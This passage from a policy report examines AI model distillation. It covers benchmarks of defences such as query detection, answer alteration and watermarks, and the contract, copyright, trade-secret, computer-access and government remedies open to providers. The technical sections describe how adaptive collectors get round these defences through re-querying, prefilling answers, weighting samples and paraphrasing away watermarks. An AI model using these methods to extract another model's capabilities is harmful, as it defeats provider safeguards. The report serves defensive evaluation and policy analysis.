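The exception is the student trained on final answers alone, whose mathematics score fell by more than half. Jiang attributes this to the missing reasoning, but the student may instead have learned from many wrong answers. Cutting a correct solution down to its final answer should leave that answer correct, yet accuracy for customers fell from 78.4% to 12.6% (last column). The software looked for markers such as an equals sign to find the answer, and it may often have extracted the wrong text. If so, the student's low score is poor evidence that hiding reasoning traces works.

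The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues has a related gap, because it doesn't report the starting model's accuracy. It compares six extraction methods, from direct imitation of the answers to training that rewards the student for resembling the teacher. With 1,000 queries each, the students averaged between 55.8% and 61.1% on six tests, and the elaborate methods did no better than direct imitation. The direct imitator scored 60.7% with 100 queries and 60.5% with 10,000, so it had probably gained little from the first 100 answers either.

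### Giving the collector a budget

A claim that a defence works is incomplete without a description of the collector. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) propose a way to write one in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* The tester states three things:

- the query budget, Q, which is how many requests the collector can send
- the data budget, D, which is how many different questions the collector has
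- the interface profile, which covers what the API lets a customer send, what the provider does to the answer, and what the customer gets back

Everything the collector does on its own computers counts as free, because the provider can't limit it.

Separating Q from D matters because a collector can ask the same question again. In the usual test, the collector asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets. Libon and colleagues repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling, with the same models and 5,231 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, but made the collector slightly more capable. They considered only settings where the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems. In the original test, a setting that cut the teacher's accuracy by about 20% cut the student's by about 40%.

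Deleting repeated text from the collected answers raised the student's accuracy above its untrained level at all five of these settings. When the collector could also send twice as many queries and ask again after a wrong answer, the student recovered almost all of the lost accuracy at the three weakest settings. Letting the collector supply the first word of the teacher's answer added about five more points. With that change and larger query budgets, the student recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy at all five settings.

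Libon and colleagues also suggest a fair minimum for Q. A defence that makes answers worse forces honest customers to ask again, so a test should allow the collector at least as many attempts as those customers need. If each attempt independently succeeds 70% of the time, a customer needs 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 attempts per question on average, so a collector with 5,231 questions should get about 7,470 queries. The real figure is higher because failures cluster on hard questions. Strengthening this defence therefore also justifies a larger query budget for the collector.

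This favours the collector in one respect, because GSM8K comes with an answer key that lets the collector identify wrong answers and ask again. A collector who wants legal writing or customer-service dialogue has no such key and would have to pay for some other check.

The interface also differs between providers. DeepSeek's API lets customers supply the start of an answer, while Anthropic removed this feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The recovery that depended on it would not carry over directly to those models, but a provider that later added the feature for customers' convenience could weaken a defence that had passed a test without it.

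*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested a collector who sends no extra queries and only gives more weight in training to the answers that help the student most. It compared antidistillation sampling with the paper's own method, Product-of-Experts, which needs less computation and blends the teacher's word probabilities with a small model's. The table gives the GSM8K results, averaged over three runs.

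| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered an ordinary student's score by 23 points but an adaptive student's by only five, about as much as the teacher lost. The ranking of the two defences also reversed when the students were adaptive, although the difference between those students was small. Antidistillation sampling nearly tripled the generation time, a far larger increase than the earlier estimate based on the models' sizes.

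### What the results show for each type of defence

Liu and colleagues tested ten defences with up to three extraction methods, using the same Qwen teacher and student as in their watermark and lineage tests. The next table shows their results alongside those of Jiang and those of Libon and colleagues.

| Type of defence | Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query detection | Liu and colleagues | Share of collecting batches flagged | Fixed list of questions: 0% to 5%. Generated questions: 100% for MMD and SEAT, 0% for PRADA |
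| Altered answers | Jiang | Student's accuracy on MATH-500 | No defence: 67.8%. Eight configurations: 63.4% to 69.4%. Final answer only: 31.4% |
| Altered answers | Libon and colleagues | Student's accuracy on GSM8K | Almost full recovery with twice the queries at the three weakest settings |
| Altered answers | Liu and colleagues | Change in student's average accuracy on six tests | −3.5 to +0.6 points |
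| Watermarks | Liu and colleagues | Separation of marked and unmarked students | Unreliable for all three watermarks |
| Lineage test | Liu and colleagues | AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 | 0.167 |

The query detectors caught generated questions but missed a fixed list of prompts, four-fifths of which real people had sent to chatbots. A collector who reuses real questions therefore looks much like a customer. The false positive rates are almost uninformative, because Liu and colleagues tested only four innocent batches of 50 queries each. PRADA wrongly flagged one batch, a rate of 25%. MMD and SEAT flagged none, but their true rates could still be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level.

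Liu and colleagues tested three methods of altering answers (antidistillation sampling, DOGe and trace rewriting) against three extraction methods each. Antidistillation sampling lowered the student's accuracy by 3.5 points when the collector used generated and follow-up questions. The other eight combinations changed accuracy by about one point or less. Even the 3.5-point drop calls for caution, because an undefended student trained by direct imitation averaged 61.1% in one other part of the benchmark and 58.3% in another, although the paper describes the same models and number of queries for both. It doesn't explain this 2.8-point difference, which is larger than the effects of those eight combinations.

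The benchmark found smaller effects than the methods' inventors did. Ma and colleagues reported large losses from trace rewriting, while the benchmark found a loss of less than one point. However, Ma and colleagues trained and tested their student models on mathematics, whereas the benchmark's questions were mostly general requests and five of its six tests were multiple choice. Both results can be right. If so, the defences protect reasoning traces against a simple collector but do little for ordinary answers.

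The benchmark tested watermarks including GINSEW, which hides a repeating signal in the teacher's choice of words. In one case, GINSEW made a marked student score more than twenty times as high as the matching unmarked student. But an unmarked student trained by a different method scored almost twice as high as that marked student, so no threshold could have separated marked students from unmarked ones.

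Liu and colleagues then rewrote the marked answers before training, either by paraphrasing them or by translating them into French and back. Paraphrasing lowered the students' accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 points, and translation lowered it by 5.2 to 11.4, so careless rewriting can make the answers less useful to a collector. The experiment could not show whether rewriting removes an inherited mark, because the researchers had found no convincing mark in the students before they tried rewriting.

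No single score can rank these defences. A watermark that identified every copy would still block none of the benefit of copying. A detector that raises the alarm after 1,000 queries would catch a campaign of 16 million exchanges early, but would be too late to stop a collector who needs only 1,000. Liu and colleagues report each measure separately for this reason. A provider should likewise choose a defence based on what it intends to do next, whether that is to close accounts, spoil a training set or bring a legal claim.

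### From a thousand queries to millions

The largest query budget in these tests was about 21,000, and most comparisons in the October benchmark used 1,000, far fewer than in the campaigns Anthropic described. A larger campaign gives a query detector more to examine and a watermark more text in which to leave a trace, so the tests probably understate how well both defences would work against one. Altered answers are likely to work less well against a large campaign than they did in the tests, because a collector with millions of answers can discard the damaged ones and still have plenty. The tests are about the right size for small collections, such as the thousand traces used to train s1.

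The models used in these tests are a bigger obstacle. The October benchmark used openly published models from 2024, and the antidistillation sampling tests used a 7-billion-parameter teacher. None of these studies tested long agent sessions or grades assigned by a model, which are among the outputs most worth protecting. Distillation from a current model may also transfer more capability than distillation from the teachers in these tests, so a defence would have more to block and collectors would have more reason to work around it.

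Providers may also use measures that these studies did not test. According to Libon and colleagues, a 2026 leak of Claude Code's source code revealed two. One added made-up tool definitions to the model's instructions in some sessions, and the other summarised the reasoning between tool calls. Allouah and colleagues did test summaries from commercial models and found that even an ordinary student model gained some ability from them.

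A provider can close much of this gap itself, because it has the current model and can license or build a strong student model. It could run the test at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries to see whether the defence blocks a larger or smaller share of the benefit as queries increase. The test should include agent tasks as well as mathematics, and the student should start out about as capable as a likely rival's model.

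### Whether raising the cost is enough

A defence that doesn't stop every collector can still be useful. By making collection slower or more expensive, it may persuade some collectors to use an open model instead, and may delay the rest until the copied model is out of date. Some researchers claim no more than this for their defences. *Caliber* (2026) describes a defence meant to raise the number of queries that extraction takes. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, present theirs as a low-cost deterrent that gives suspected collectors answers full of digressions, false starts or jargon.

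Under this standard, a defence can succeed even if every student eventually recovers, but the provider has to measure the cost. It can set a target, such as a student that solves 60% of a private set of problems, and hire two equally skilled teams to reach it, one with the defence on and one with it off. Using one team for both would be misleading, because it would be faster the second time. The provider then calculates

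cost multiplier = cost with the defence / cost without it

and records the extra days. The cost should include queries, accounts, rewriting, staff time and failed training runs. If the provider replaces its best model every three months, a delay of one month uses up a third of the time in which the copy would be current.

The money involved looks small. Doubling the queries, which defeated the weaker settings of antidistillation sampling, would raise the earlier estimate for 16 million short exchanges to about $1.3 million, or $134,000 at proxy resellers' prices. Having an open model rewrite all 16 million answers would take about 64 billion input and output tokens, which would cost $12,800 at an assumed $0.20 per million. Neither sum would stop a large laboratory, though the first might deter a small one. Delay and wasted staff time are therefore the stronger part of the argument, but none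 of these studies measured either.

The comparison should include the provider's costs. If a defence doubles a collector's bill for queries but triples the time the provider's computers spend on each answer, it may hurt the provider more than the collector. Using the defence only on suspected collectors reduces the extra computing time, but then its success depends on how well the detector identifies them.

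Ngo and Chattopadhyay simulated a detector that misses some queries. When their defence altered every answer, it lowered student models' accuracy on mathematics by about 6% to 12%. The drop became pronounced only when at least 75% of the training answers were altered, and at 50% or below the students did about as well as with no defence. The defence still worked after a simple paraphrasing tool reworded the answers, but a strong language model could rewrite them into good training data.

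In the October benchmark, the detectors flagged at most 5% of the batches from the fixed list of questions. A provider that combined one of those detectors with this defence would have altered too few of the answers to a collector using that list to matter, even though each part had worked in a separate test. The provider therefore needs to test the whole chain together, from the first query to the trained student model.

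## Suing under contract, copyright, trade secret and computer access law

A provider can sue when technical defences fail, but no American statute prohibits distillation by name, so it has to fit the facts into older kinds of claim. The technique itself is not illegal, as the Khaleej Times version of the Reuters investigation, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), states, but a campaign run through false accounts may be. Tiwari, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, examines contract, copyright, trade secret and computer access law and concludes that none is sufficient alone.

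### Breach of contract

Breach of contract is the most direct claim. The provider must show that the customer agreed to its terms, broke one of them and caused a loss by doing so.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals, forbid customers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" or to extract answers automatically. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with businesses contains a similar ban and also forbids them to buy, sell or transfer API keys. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may not access its services to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", or resell the services without approval. Google's policies also forbid distillation, according to the Atlantic Council.

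Small differences in wording could decide a case. OpenAI restricts what customers do with the answers at any time, while Anthropic's commercial clause restricts accessing the service in order to build a competitor. A customer who gathered answers for an honest project and decided a year later to train a rival model on them would break OpenAI's rule, but could argue that they didn't break Anthropic's because they had no plan to compete when they accessed the service. Anthropic could close this gap by adding a few words to its clause.

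A contract binds only the people who agreed to it (a principle called privity). Tiwari points out that a competitor who buys answers from a data broker, or sends queries through an intermediary, may not breach any contract. Anthropic's customers also promise not to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model, so a reseller that knowingly supplies a collector breaks its own contract. Anthropic might then sue the collector for inducing that breach, a separate wrong under California law. Anthropic would have to prove that the collector knew about the contract and acted to bring about the breach.

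### Proving the breach and the loss

A defendant may admit to collecting the answers but deny training on them. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, notes that developers also use other companies' models to check their own, which produces the same large volumes of structured queries. Elon Musk gave this explanation in court for xAI's use of OpenAI's models, calling it standard practice to validate one AI with others. The provider would need the defendant's internal records to show how the defendant used the answers. OpenAI could also argue that checking a rival model against OpenAI's answers counts as using them to "develop" that model.

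Proving the loss may be harder. If Moonshot's Kimi K3 took customers from Anthropic, Anthropic would have to show how many K3 won through collected answers rather than through its size, design or price. Independent analysts disagree about how much each of these contributed.

Anthropic's contract would also limit what it could win. The commercial terms exclude lost profits for both sides and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. At the prices assumed earlier, the accounts in the February accusation would have paid $672,000 in total for short exchanges. If the commercial terms covered them all, Anthropic could recover no more than that in damages. California law, which governs these terms for customers outside Europe, does not let people use a contract to escape liability for their own fraud, so Anthropic could try to avoid the cap by proving that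 the collectors opened their accounts fraudulently.

OpenAI's more carefully written business agreement lets it claim lost profits from a customer who breaks the ban on competing models. The agreement's cap on total damages does not apply to wilful misconduct, which would probably include deliberately training a rival model through disguised accounts.

Both companies send most disputes to private arbitration but can still ask a court to order a stop to the misuse. Such an order may be more useful than damages while the collector is still active, but it is much less useful once the collector has published the student model's weights.

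If the collector is in China, the provider also has to enforce any award or judgment there. An arbitration award is more likely to be enforced than an American court judgment. China has joined the New York Convention, which requires Chinese courts to enforce foreign awards with limited exceptions, but it has no comparable treaty with the United States for court judgments. The provider must first link the company to accounts that other people opened, and a Chinese court could still refuse enforcement on grounds of public policy. Suing is more practical when the company has American customers, property or investors.

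### Copyright in the answers

To win a copyright case, a provider must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied protected material. In the United States, it would probably fail the first requirement because its model's outputs have no human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that copyright requires a human author, rejecting computer scientist Stephen Thaler's attempt to register a picture with his machine as the sole author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. The ruling still allows copyright for people who add enough creative work of their own, but this helps a customer who edits the answers more than the provider whose model generated them.

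Some other countries grant copyright in AI outputs more readily, though not necessarily to the provider. British law gives the copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation, which could be the provider or the customer. The British government has consulted on abolishing this rule. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man owned the copyright in a picture he had made with an image generator, because his prompts and choices reflected his own creative judgment.

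These foreign rules matter less than they might, because OpenAI and Anthropic both assign any rights they have in the outputs to the customer. Anthropic makes the assignment conditional on compliance with its terms, so it could argue that it kept the rights in outputs given to a collector. But Anthropic also agrees in the same clause that the customer owns the outputs, which weakens that argument.

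A provider with a valid copyright would then face the question of whether the student model itself contains copies of the provider's answers. Courts disagree on whether models contain copies of their training works, according to The Decoder's *Encyclopedia Britannica sues OpenAI for training on nearly 100,000 articles without permission*. A Munich court held that the weights of two OpenAI models contained song lyrics and that this was a form of reproduction. The UK High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the weights of an image model store learned patterns and not the works themselves. A collector who saves answers in a training set has copied them either way, so the disagreement mainly affects whether a court could act against the finished model.

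An American collector would also plead fair use, which allows some copying without permission, especially for a new purpose. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, suggests that the provider's best reply is *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. In that case, a court rejected the fair use defence of a start-up that had copied summaries of legal points from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing research tool.

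AI companies can't comfortably use that case, because they rely on fair use themselves. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a judge held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. When five publishers sued Meta in May 2026, Meta again argued that training on copyrighted material can be fair use (Associated Press, *Mark Zuckerberg 'personally authorized' Meta's copyright infringement, publishers allege*, 2026). The US Justice Department supported OpenAI's version of the argument on 1 September 2026, a week before the three agencies condemned distillation (Klaassen, *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, 2026).

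A provider could try to distinguish its case by showing harm to its market. In 2025 a judge ruled for Meta because a group of authors had not shown enough market harm, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Five publishers sue Meta over Llama training data*. A provider might have better evidence, because a student model competes directly with its teacher. But authors say chatbots compete with their books too, and they could cite a provider's win on this ground as precedent.

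### Trade secrets and mass scraping

A trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because others don't generally know it and can't readily find it out. The owner also has to show misappropriation, for example that someone acquired the secret by improper means. Tishler, a lawyer, thinks a leading model's weights and its developer's training methods easily meet the definition. It is less clear that the model's answers do, because the provider sells them to the public. American law also doesn't count reverse engineering, which is studying a lawfully bought product to learn how it works, as improper means.

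*Compulife Software v. Newman* is the most useful precedent for a provider. Anyone could get insurance quotes from Compulife's database through a public website. The defendants hired a hacker whose program collected more than 43 million quotes in four days, and used them in a competing service. In 2020 the federal appeals court that covers Florida accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret even though each quote was public. It reasoned that "using a bot to collect an otherwise infeasible amount of data" might be improper. In 2024 it upheld a finding that the scraping was improper, and repeated that conduct can be improper without breaking another law.

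A provider could describe a large distillation campaign in similar terms. Johnson reported that the nearly 29 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba took place over six weeks. That is almost 690,000 a day, far more than people in a single office could type by hand. But it is only 27 a day for each of the 25,000 accounts, which is ordinary use, so the provider would have to prove that one operator controlled the accounts. The argument fails against a collector who needs only a thousand traces, because a few people could gather those by hand.

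The secret is also harder to identify in a distillation case than in Compulife, where competitors took a large part of the database itself. A distiller never receives the teacher's weights, so the provider has to argue that the model's learned abilities are the secret and that enough answers reveal them. Anthropic's commercial terms make this argument harder because they class the answers as the customer's confidential information and do not claim them as Anthropic's.

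Tiwari also points out that Compulife's competitors exceeded the implied permission that a public website gives its visitors, whereas a paying API customer has express permission to send queries. The 2024 court noted that the competitors could not have scraped the site without copying the order of Compulife's copyrighted code, but a distiller copies no code.

A trade secret claim would be stronger for hidden reasoning traces than for ordinary answers, because the provider keeps the traces secret. Using a prompt to trick the model into writing them out is also closer to bypassing a security measure than to studying a product. The collector could reply that the model had only invented a plausible explanation. To rebut this, the provider would have to compare that text with the hidden trace, which would mean disclosing at least some of its secret to the court.

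Tishler knew of no published decision on distillation and trade secrets in May 2026. She also notes a risk to companies that took no part in the collection, because someone who acquires a secret can be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that another person obtained it improperly. A start-up might build a product on a freely downloadable model and learn a year later that the model's developer had distilled it in breach of a provider's terms. Courts have not decided how much that start-up should have checked, but every public accusation against a named model makes it harder for companies using that model to claim they didn't know.

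### Computer access after a lie or a ban

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one was given. A company can usually sue under it only if the intrusion cost it at least $5,000 in a year. It can count money spent investigating and repairing the damage towards that sum, but generally not sales lost to a copied model.

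A customer who opens an account honestly and then uses the answers to train a rival is probably safe from this claim. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and had only misused what he found there. Tiwari applies the same reasoning to a distiller with a valid key and a paid subscription.

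The law is less clear on accounts obtained by deceit. Suppose a collector passes an identity check with a passport borrowed from someone in Indonesia. The provider can argue that it authorised only the passport's owner and that the collector got around a barrier meant to keep it out. The collector can answer that the provider did open the account, and that lying on a form breaches a contract but does not bypass a technical barrier. The Supreme Court expressly left open whether only technical barriers count or whether contractual limits do too. A real identity check should therefore help the provider in court more than asking customers to type in their country.

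A provider has a much stronger case once it has banned the user. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company logged in to Facebook with the permission of Facebook users. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled that breaking Facebook's terms was not enough by itself to make this unlawful, but that the company had no authorisation once Facebook sent it a letter ordering it to stop. The company carried on after the letter and got around a block on its network addresses.

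When a provider closes accounts that it attributes to a laboratory, it should also write to that laboratory by name and withdraw all permission to use its services. The letter costs almost nothing and strengthens the provider's claim over any account the laboratory uses afterwards. The provider must still prove who is behind those accounts, which is the expensive part.

### Two million purchased conversations

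Suppose a reseller has logged two million conversations that its customers had with a provider's model through accounts the provider never approved for resale. A firm with no account of its own buys the logs and trains a rival model on them. The table compares this with a case in which the firm ordered the conversations in advance and supplied the prompts.

| Claim | Against the reseller | Against the firm, if it bought existing logs | Against the firm, if it ordered the conversations |
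|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Strong, because it resold access without approval | Weak, because it agreed to nothing | Weak directly, but possible for inducing the reseller's breach |
| Copyright | Very weak in the US | Very weak in the US | Very weak in the US |
| Trade secret | Uncertain, because each answer went to a paying user | Weak, because real customers asked the questions one at a time | Better, because scripted mass collection resembles *Compulife* |
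| Computer access | Possible, if it used false identities or returned after a ban | Very weak, because it never connected to the provider's computers | Possible, if it knowingly directed unauthorised access |

What the firm knew matters for several of these claims. If the reseller advertised its logs as Claude conversations at a tenth of the official price, the firm would struggle to argue that it had no reason for suspicion. That argument would be more credible if the firm had bought a dataset labelled as customer-service dialogue from a broker who had bought it from someone else. For the trade secret claim, the firm's knowledge matters only if the logs were a trade secret in the first place.

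If the firm had an account with the provider, the provider could sue it for breach of contract, but might not win. OpenAI's business agreement bans customers from using "Output" to develop competing models, but it also states that responses generated for other users are not the customer's output. The firm could argue that the ban therefore covers only answers to its own prompts. OpenAI could rule out this argument by extending the ban to any answer from its models, whoever requested it.

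The provider would probably sue the reseller first, even though the damages might be small. If each conversation was one short exchange, the reseller would have paid about $84,000 for them at the official prices assumed earlier, and terms like Anthropic's would cap damages at the reseller's fees for the year. The reseller's sales records might be worth more to the provider than the damages, because they could identify the buyer. A watermark in the firm's model could also suggest that the firm was the buyer, but it would not make the firm a party to the contract.

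The reseller's customers may have better copyright claims than the provider, because they wrote their own prompts and some will have pasted in reports, stories or code that they own.

### The suits filed so far

As of December 2026, no provider appears to have filed a public lawsuit over distillation. When Lichtenberg (2026) covered Anthropic's February accusation against three companies in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against them. A provider may have taken a direct customer to private arbitration without outsiders hearing of it.

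The weaknesses of the four claims probably explain much of this restraint. A lawsuit would also be riskier than a blog post. The defendant could demand evidence of how the provider identified the accounts, and disclosing it would help other collectors avoid detection. The defendant could also ask embarrassing questions about where the provider got its own training data.

The closest suit concerns a licensed database. In November 2025, the legal research company Fastcase sued the AI start-up Alexi, alleging that Alexi had breached a 2021 licence by using Fastcase's data to build a competing product. Fastcase's claims include breach of contract and trade secret misappropriation. According to LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*, it asked for damages, Alexi's profits, a permanent injunction and the destruction of both the trained data and the model weights.

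Alexi denies any breach. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* reports that Alexi told Fastcase their agreement was never meant to stop it from using the data as source material for its AI product. In December 2025, Alexi asked the court to restore the parties' previous relationship while the case continued. The following month it countersued, accusing Fastcase of weaponising the legal system (Lidgett, 2026, *AI Firm Countersues Legal Publisher For Breach Of Contract*).

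A ruling on the request to destroy the weights would matter to AI providers, because damages do little to stop a rival model that is already on sale. But Fastcase has an easier case than those providers would, because it is suing a known customer in its own country over data it supplied under a licence.

### The case against the bans

Critics also question whether providers should be able to impose these bans at all. General-purpose models compete with many kinds of software, so a ban on building competing products can cover much of the industry. In its consumer terms, Anthropic forbids using Claude to develop competing products or services, "including to develop or train" AI models. If every leading provider has such a rule, a small developer can't lawfully learn from any of their models at the ordinary price.

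Researchers and companies that make compatible products face similar uncertainty. A university team that distils a model to study it may not know whether the result counts as a competitor. A developer that wants its model to handle the same tool calls as Claude, so that customers can switch easily, may need many of Claude's answers to get this right. OpenAI and Anthropic both relax their consumer bans on reverse engineering where the law requires it, but neither extends that exception to its ban on competing models.

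Providers allow some training on their models' outputs. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023), customers could use outputs to train models that mainly classify or organise data, such as by sorting incoming mail. OpenAI's later business agreement also refers to permitted exceptions. These exceptions cover many ordinary businesses, but not a start-up that wants to build a cheaper chatbot.

Whether the bans seriously harm competition depends on what other models rivals can use. The bans shut rivals out most where no open model gives comparable answers, and those answers are also the ones the provider most wants to protect. A US antitrust claim would usually have to show that the provider has market power, which is difficult while several companies sell comparable models.

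The charge of double standards is easier to understand. Johnson notes that critics accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of building their businesses on other people's work, taken almost entirely without consent or payment. Lichtenberg found that many commentators were sceptical of Anthropic's February accusation for this reason, and some brought up a separate dispute over its scraping of Reddit.

Anthropic says in *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* that it has the ban because models trained on Claude's answers will lack its safety measures, because it can't monitor how people use those models, and because customers who train competing models exploit its infrastructure and investment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar safety argument in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* and says that it does not want to discourage authorised distillation.

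Little published evidence supports the safety argument. The investment argument is stronger, but authors and publishers also invest in their work. The providers' best answer is that a collector may break a promise not to train a rival, give a false name and return after a ban, while a developer reading a public web page does none of these things. This conduct justifies suing over the broken promise and the false accounts, but it does not justify calling the training itself theft, at least for companies that describe their own training on other people's books as fair use.

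The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, supports action against unauthorised distillation but warns that careless measures would damage the wider AI industry. Tiwari, who wants Congress to act, would exempt legitimate research, interoperability testing and benchmarking from any new law. Providers could write the same exemptions into their contracts now and offer rivals a licence to distil at a stated price. A ban on unlicensed distillation would then be easier to defend in court. If rivals had paid the stated price, providers could also use it to calculate damages instead of guessing how many customers a copied model took.

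## What governments can add

A government can publish standards, make it legally safer for companies to warn one another about collectors, and punish a foreign company that an American court can't reach. The table lists the American tools from mild to severe.

| Tool | Legal basis | Likely effect on a collector | Who else bears a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared warnings | Antitrust guidance and a 2015 law on cybersecurity information | Loses accounts at several providers at once | Customers whom one firm flags by mistake |
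| Guidance and standards | Agencies' existing powers | Small, unless providers adopt them | Providers that follow them |
| Public naming | Agencies can do it now, and a bill would require it | Loses some customers and partners | Companies that built on its models |
| Entity List | Export control law | Loses access to American chips and software | American exporters |
| Asset blocking | Emergency economic powers | Loses American customers, investors and payments | Anyone who does business with it |
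| Limits on access to a model | Export control law | Loses direct access to that model | Every customer the limit covers |

### Letting competitors warn one another

A collector that loses its accounts at one provider can move to another the same day. Suppose three providers each have a 30% chance of spotting an operation in a given week. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%, and a warning would let the others act too. The real gain would be smaller, because traffic that looks normal to one provider will often look normal to all three.

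Only a few kinds of information are useful to share. Just Security mentions signs of a break-in, signatures of fraudulent account networks and new techniques. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchange some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, but Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

Antitrust law is a concern because competitors can exchange information to fix prices or shut out a rival. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an exchange against the harm to competition, a test called the rule of reason. Just Security expects narrow sharing of security information to pass this test, but courts would judge each case separately, so cautious company lawyers will slow the sharing down.

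The risk depends on what the firms exchange. If Anthropic sends OpenAI a prompt template that collectors use, OpenAI can look for it and decide for itself how to treat each account. If the two agree on a list of companies that neither will serve, that looks much more like a boycott, especially since the listed companies would be their competitors.

The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar worry in 2014 with a joint statement that they did not believe antitrust law "is — or should be — a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The Law Reform Institute, where the Just Security article's author works, has asked them for an equivalent statement on distillation. Issuing one would take almost no effort, but it would not stop a company that lost access from bringing its own antitrust suit.

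A statute gives stronger protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law and keeps commercial information given to the government confidential, as Brown (2026) explains in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to a threat, according to Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it’s too late?*

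The Act only partly covers sharing information about distillation. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that solely breaches consumer terms of service, and it does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists. It may cover warnings about stolen identities or attempts to get around a network block, but probably not a warning about a paying subscriber who only trains a rival model on the answers. Just Security has proposed that Congress add an explicit exemption for sharing information about specified AI security risks, which would remove this doubt.

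Congress has also renewed the Act only for short periods. It lapsed during the government shutdown of October 2025 and again in early 2026. A stopgap funding law then extended it from 30 September 2026 to 11 December. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has held up a long extension because he wants it to address free speech, as Federal News Network reported in *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

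The 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on threat data sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. But the companies involved already had ten years' practice. Companies starting a new kind of exchange about distillation have more reason to wait for settled law.

The American agencies' September advisory calls for cloud platforms and aggregators to join the exchange too, because they can often distinguish between customers who look like a single customer to the model provider.

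### Guidance and standards

On 23 April 2026, the White House set out its policy in NSTM-4, a memorandum from Michael Kratsios to the heads of federal departments. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), it commits the government to sharing information about collectors with American AI companies, helping those companies coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

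None of the four sets a binding rule for companies. Defense One (2026) noted that the memo did not name any company accused of distillation. Kratsios conceded that models built by distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. But he argued that they let foreign companies sell products that match the originals on selected benchmarks at a lower cost.

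The government has acted on parts of the memo. The day after its release, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent Beijing a formal message. The agencies' September advisory gave practical advice and named six companies, but its advice to alter answers in secret can create problems for providers that follow it.

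Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October 2026. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would work with industry to define what counts as a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing such attacks, MeriTalk reported.

The timetable is slow. NIST would have 180 days after enactment to begin talks with companies. The bill sets no deadline for establishing the standards, but NIST would have to publish them within a year of doing so. If establishing them took a year, the standards could appear two and a half years after the bill became law. By then collectors would probably have changed their methods several times.

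NIST could still settle some lasting questions, such as how to test a detector on innocent accounts and how to test a defence against an adaptive collector. A standard for these tests would let providers compare products. Following a government standard would also help a provider show in court that it had taken reasonable steps to protect a trade secret. But the largest providers will probably have the most influence on the drafting, and might produce a standard that a small developer can't afford to meet.

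### What the Model Theft Act covers

The main proposal for punishing collectors is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), which Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The details below come from the bill as introduced.

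Section 3 defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or breach terms that specifically forbid training on the model's outputs. A customer who gives a real name and pays the full price can therefore still be an attacker if they breach those terms, and a provider can widen what counts as an attack by rewriting its contract.

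The bill's penalties apply only to an "entity of concern". This means a foreign person or company based in or controlled from China, Russia or another designated country, or any other foreign person who carries out such an attack. The table applies the definitions to six cases.

| Case | Would the penalties apply? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory trains on Claude's answers gathered through false accounts | Yes |
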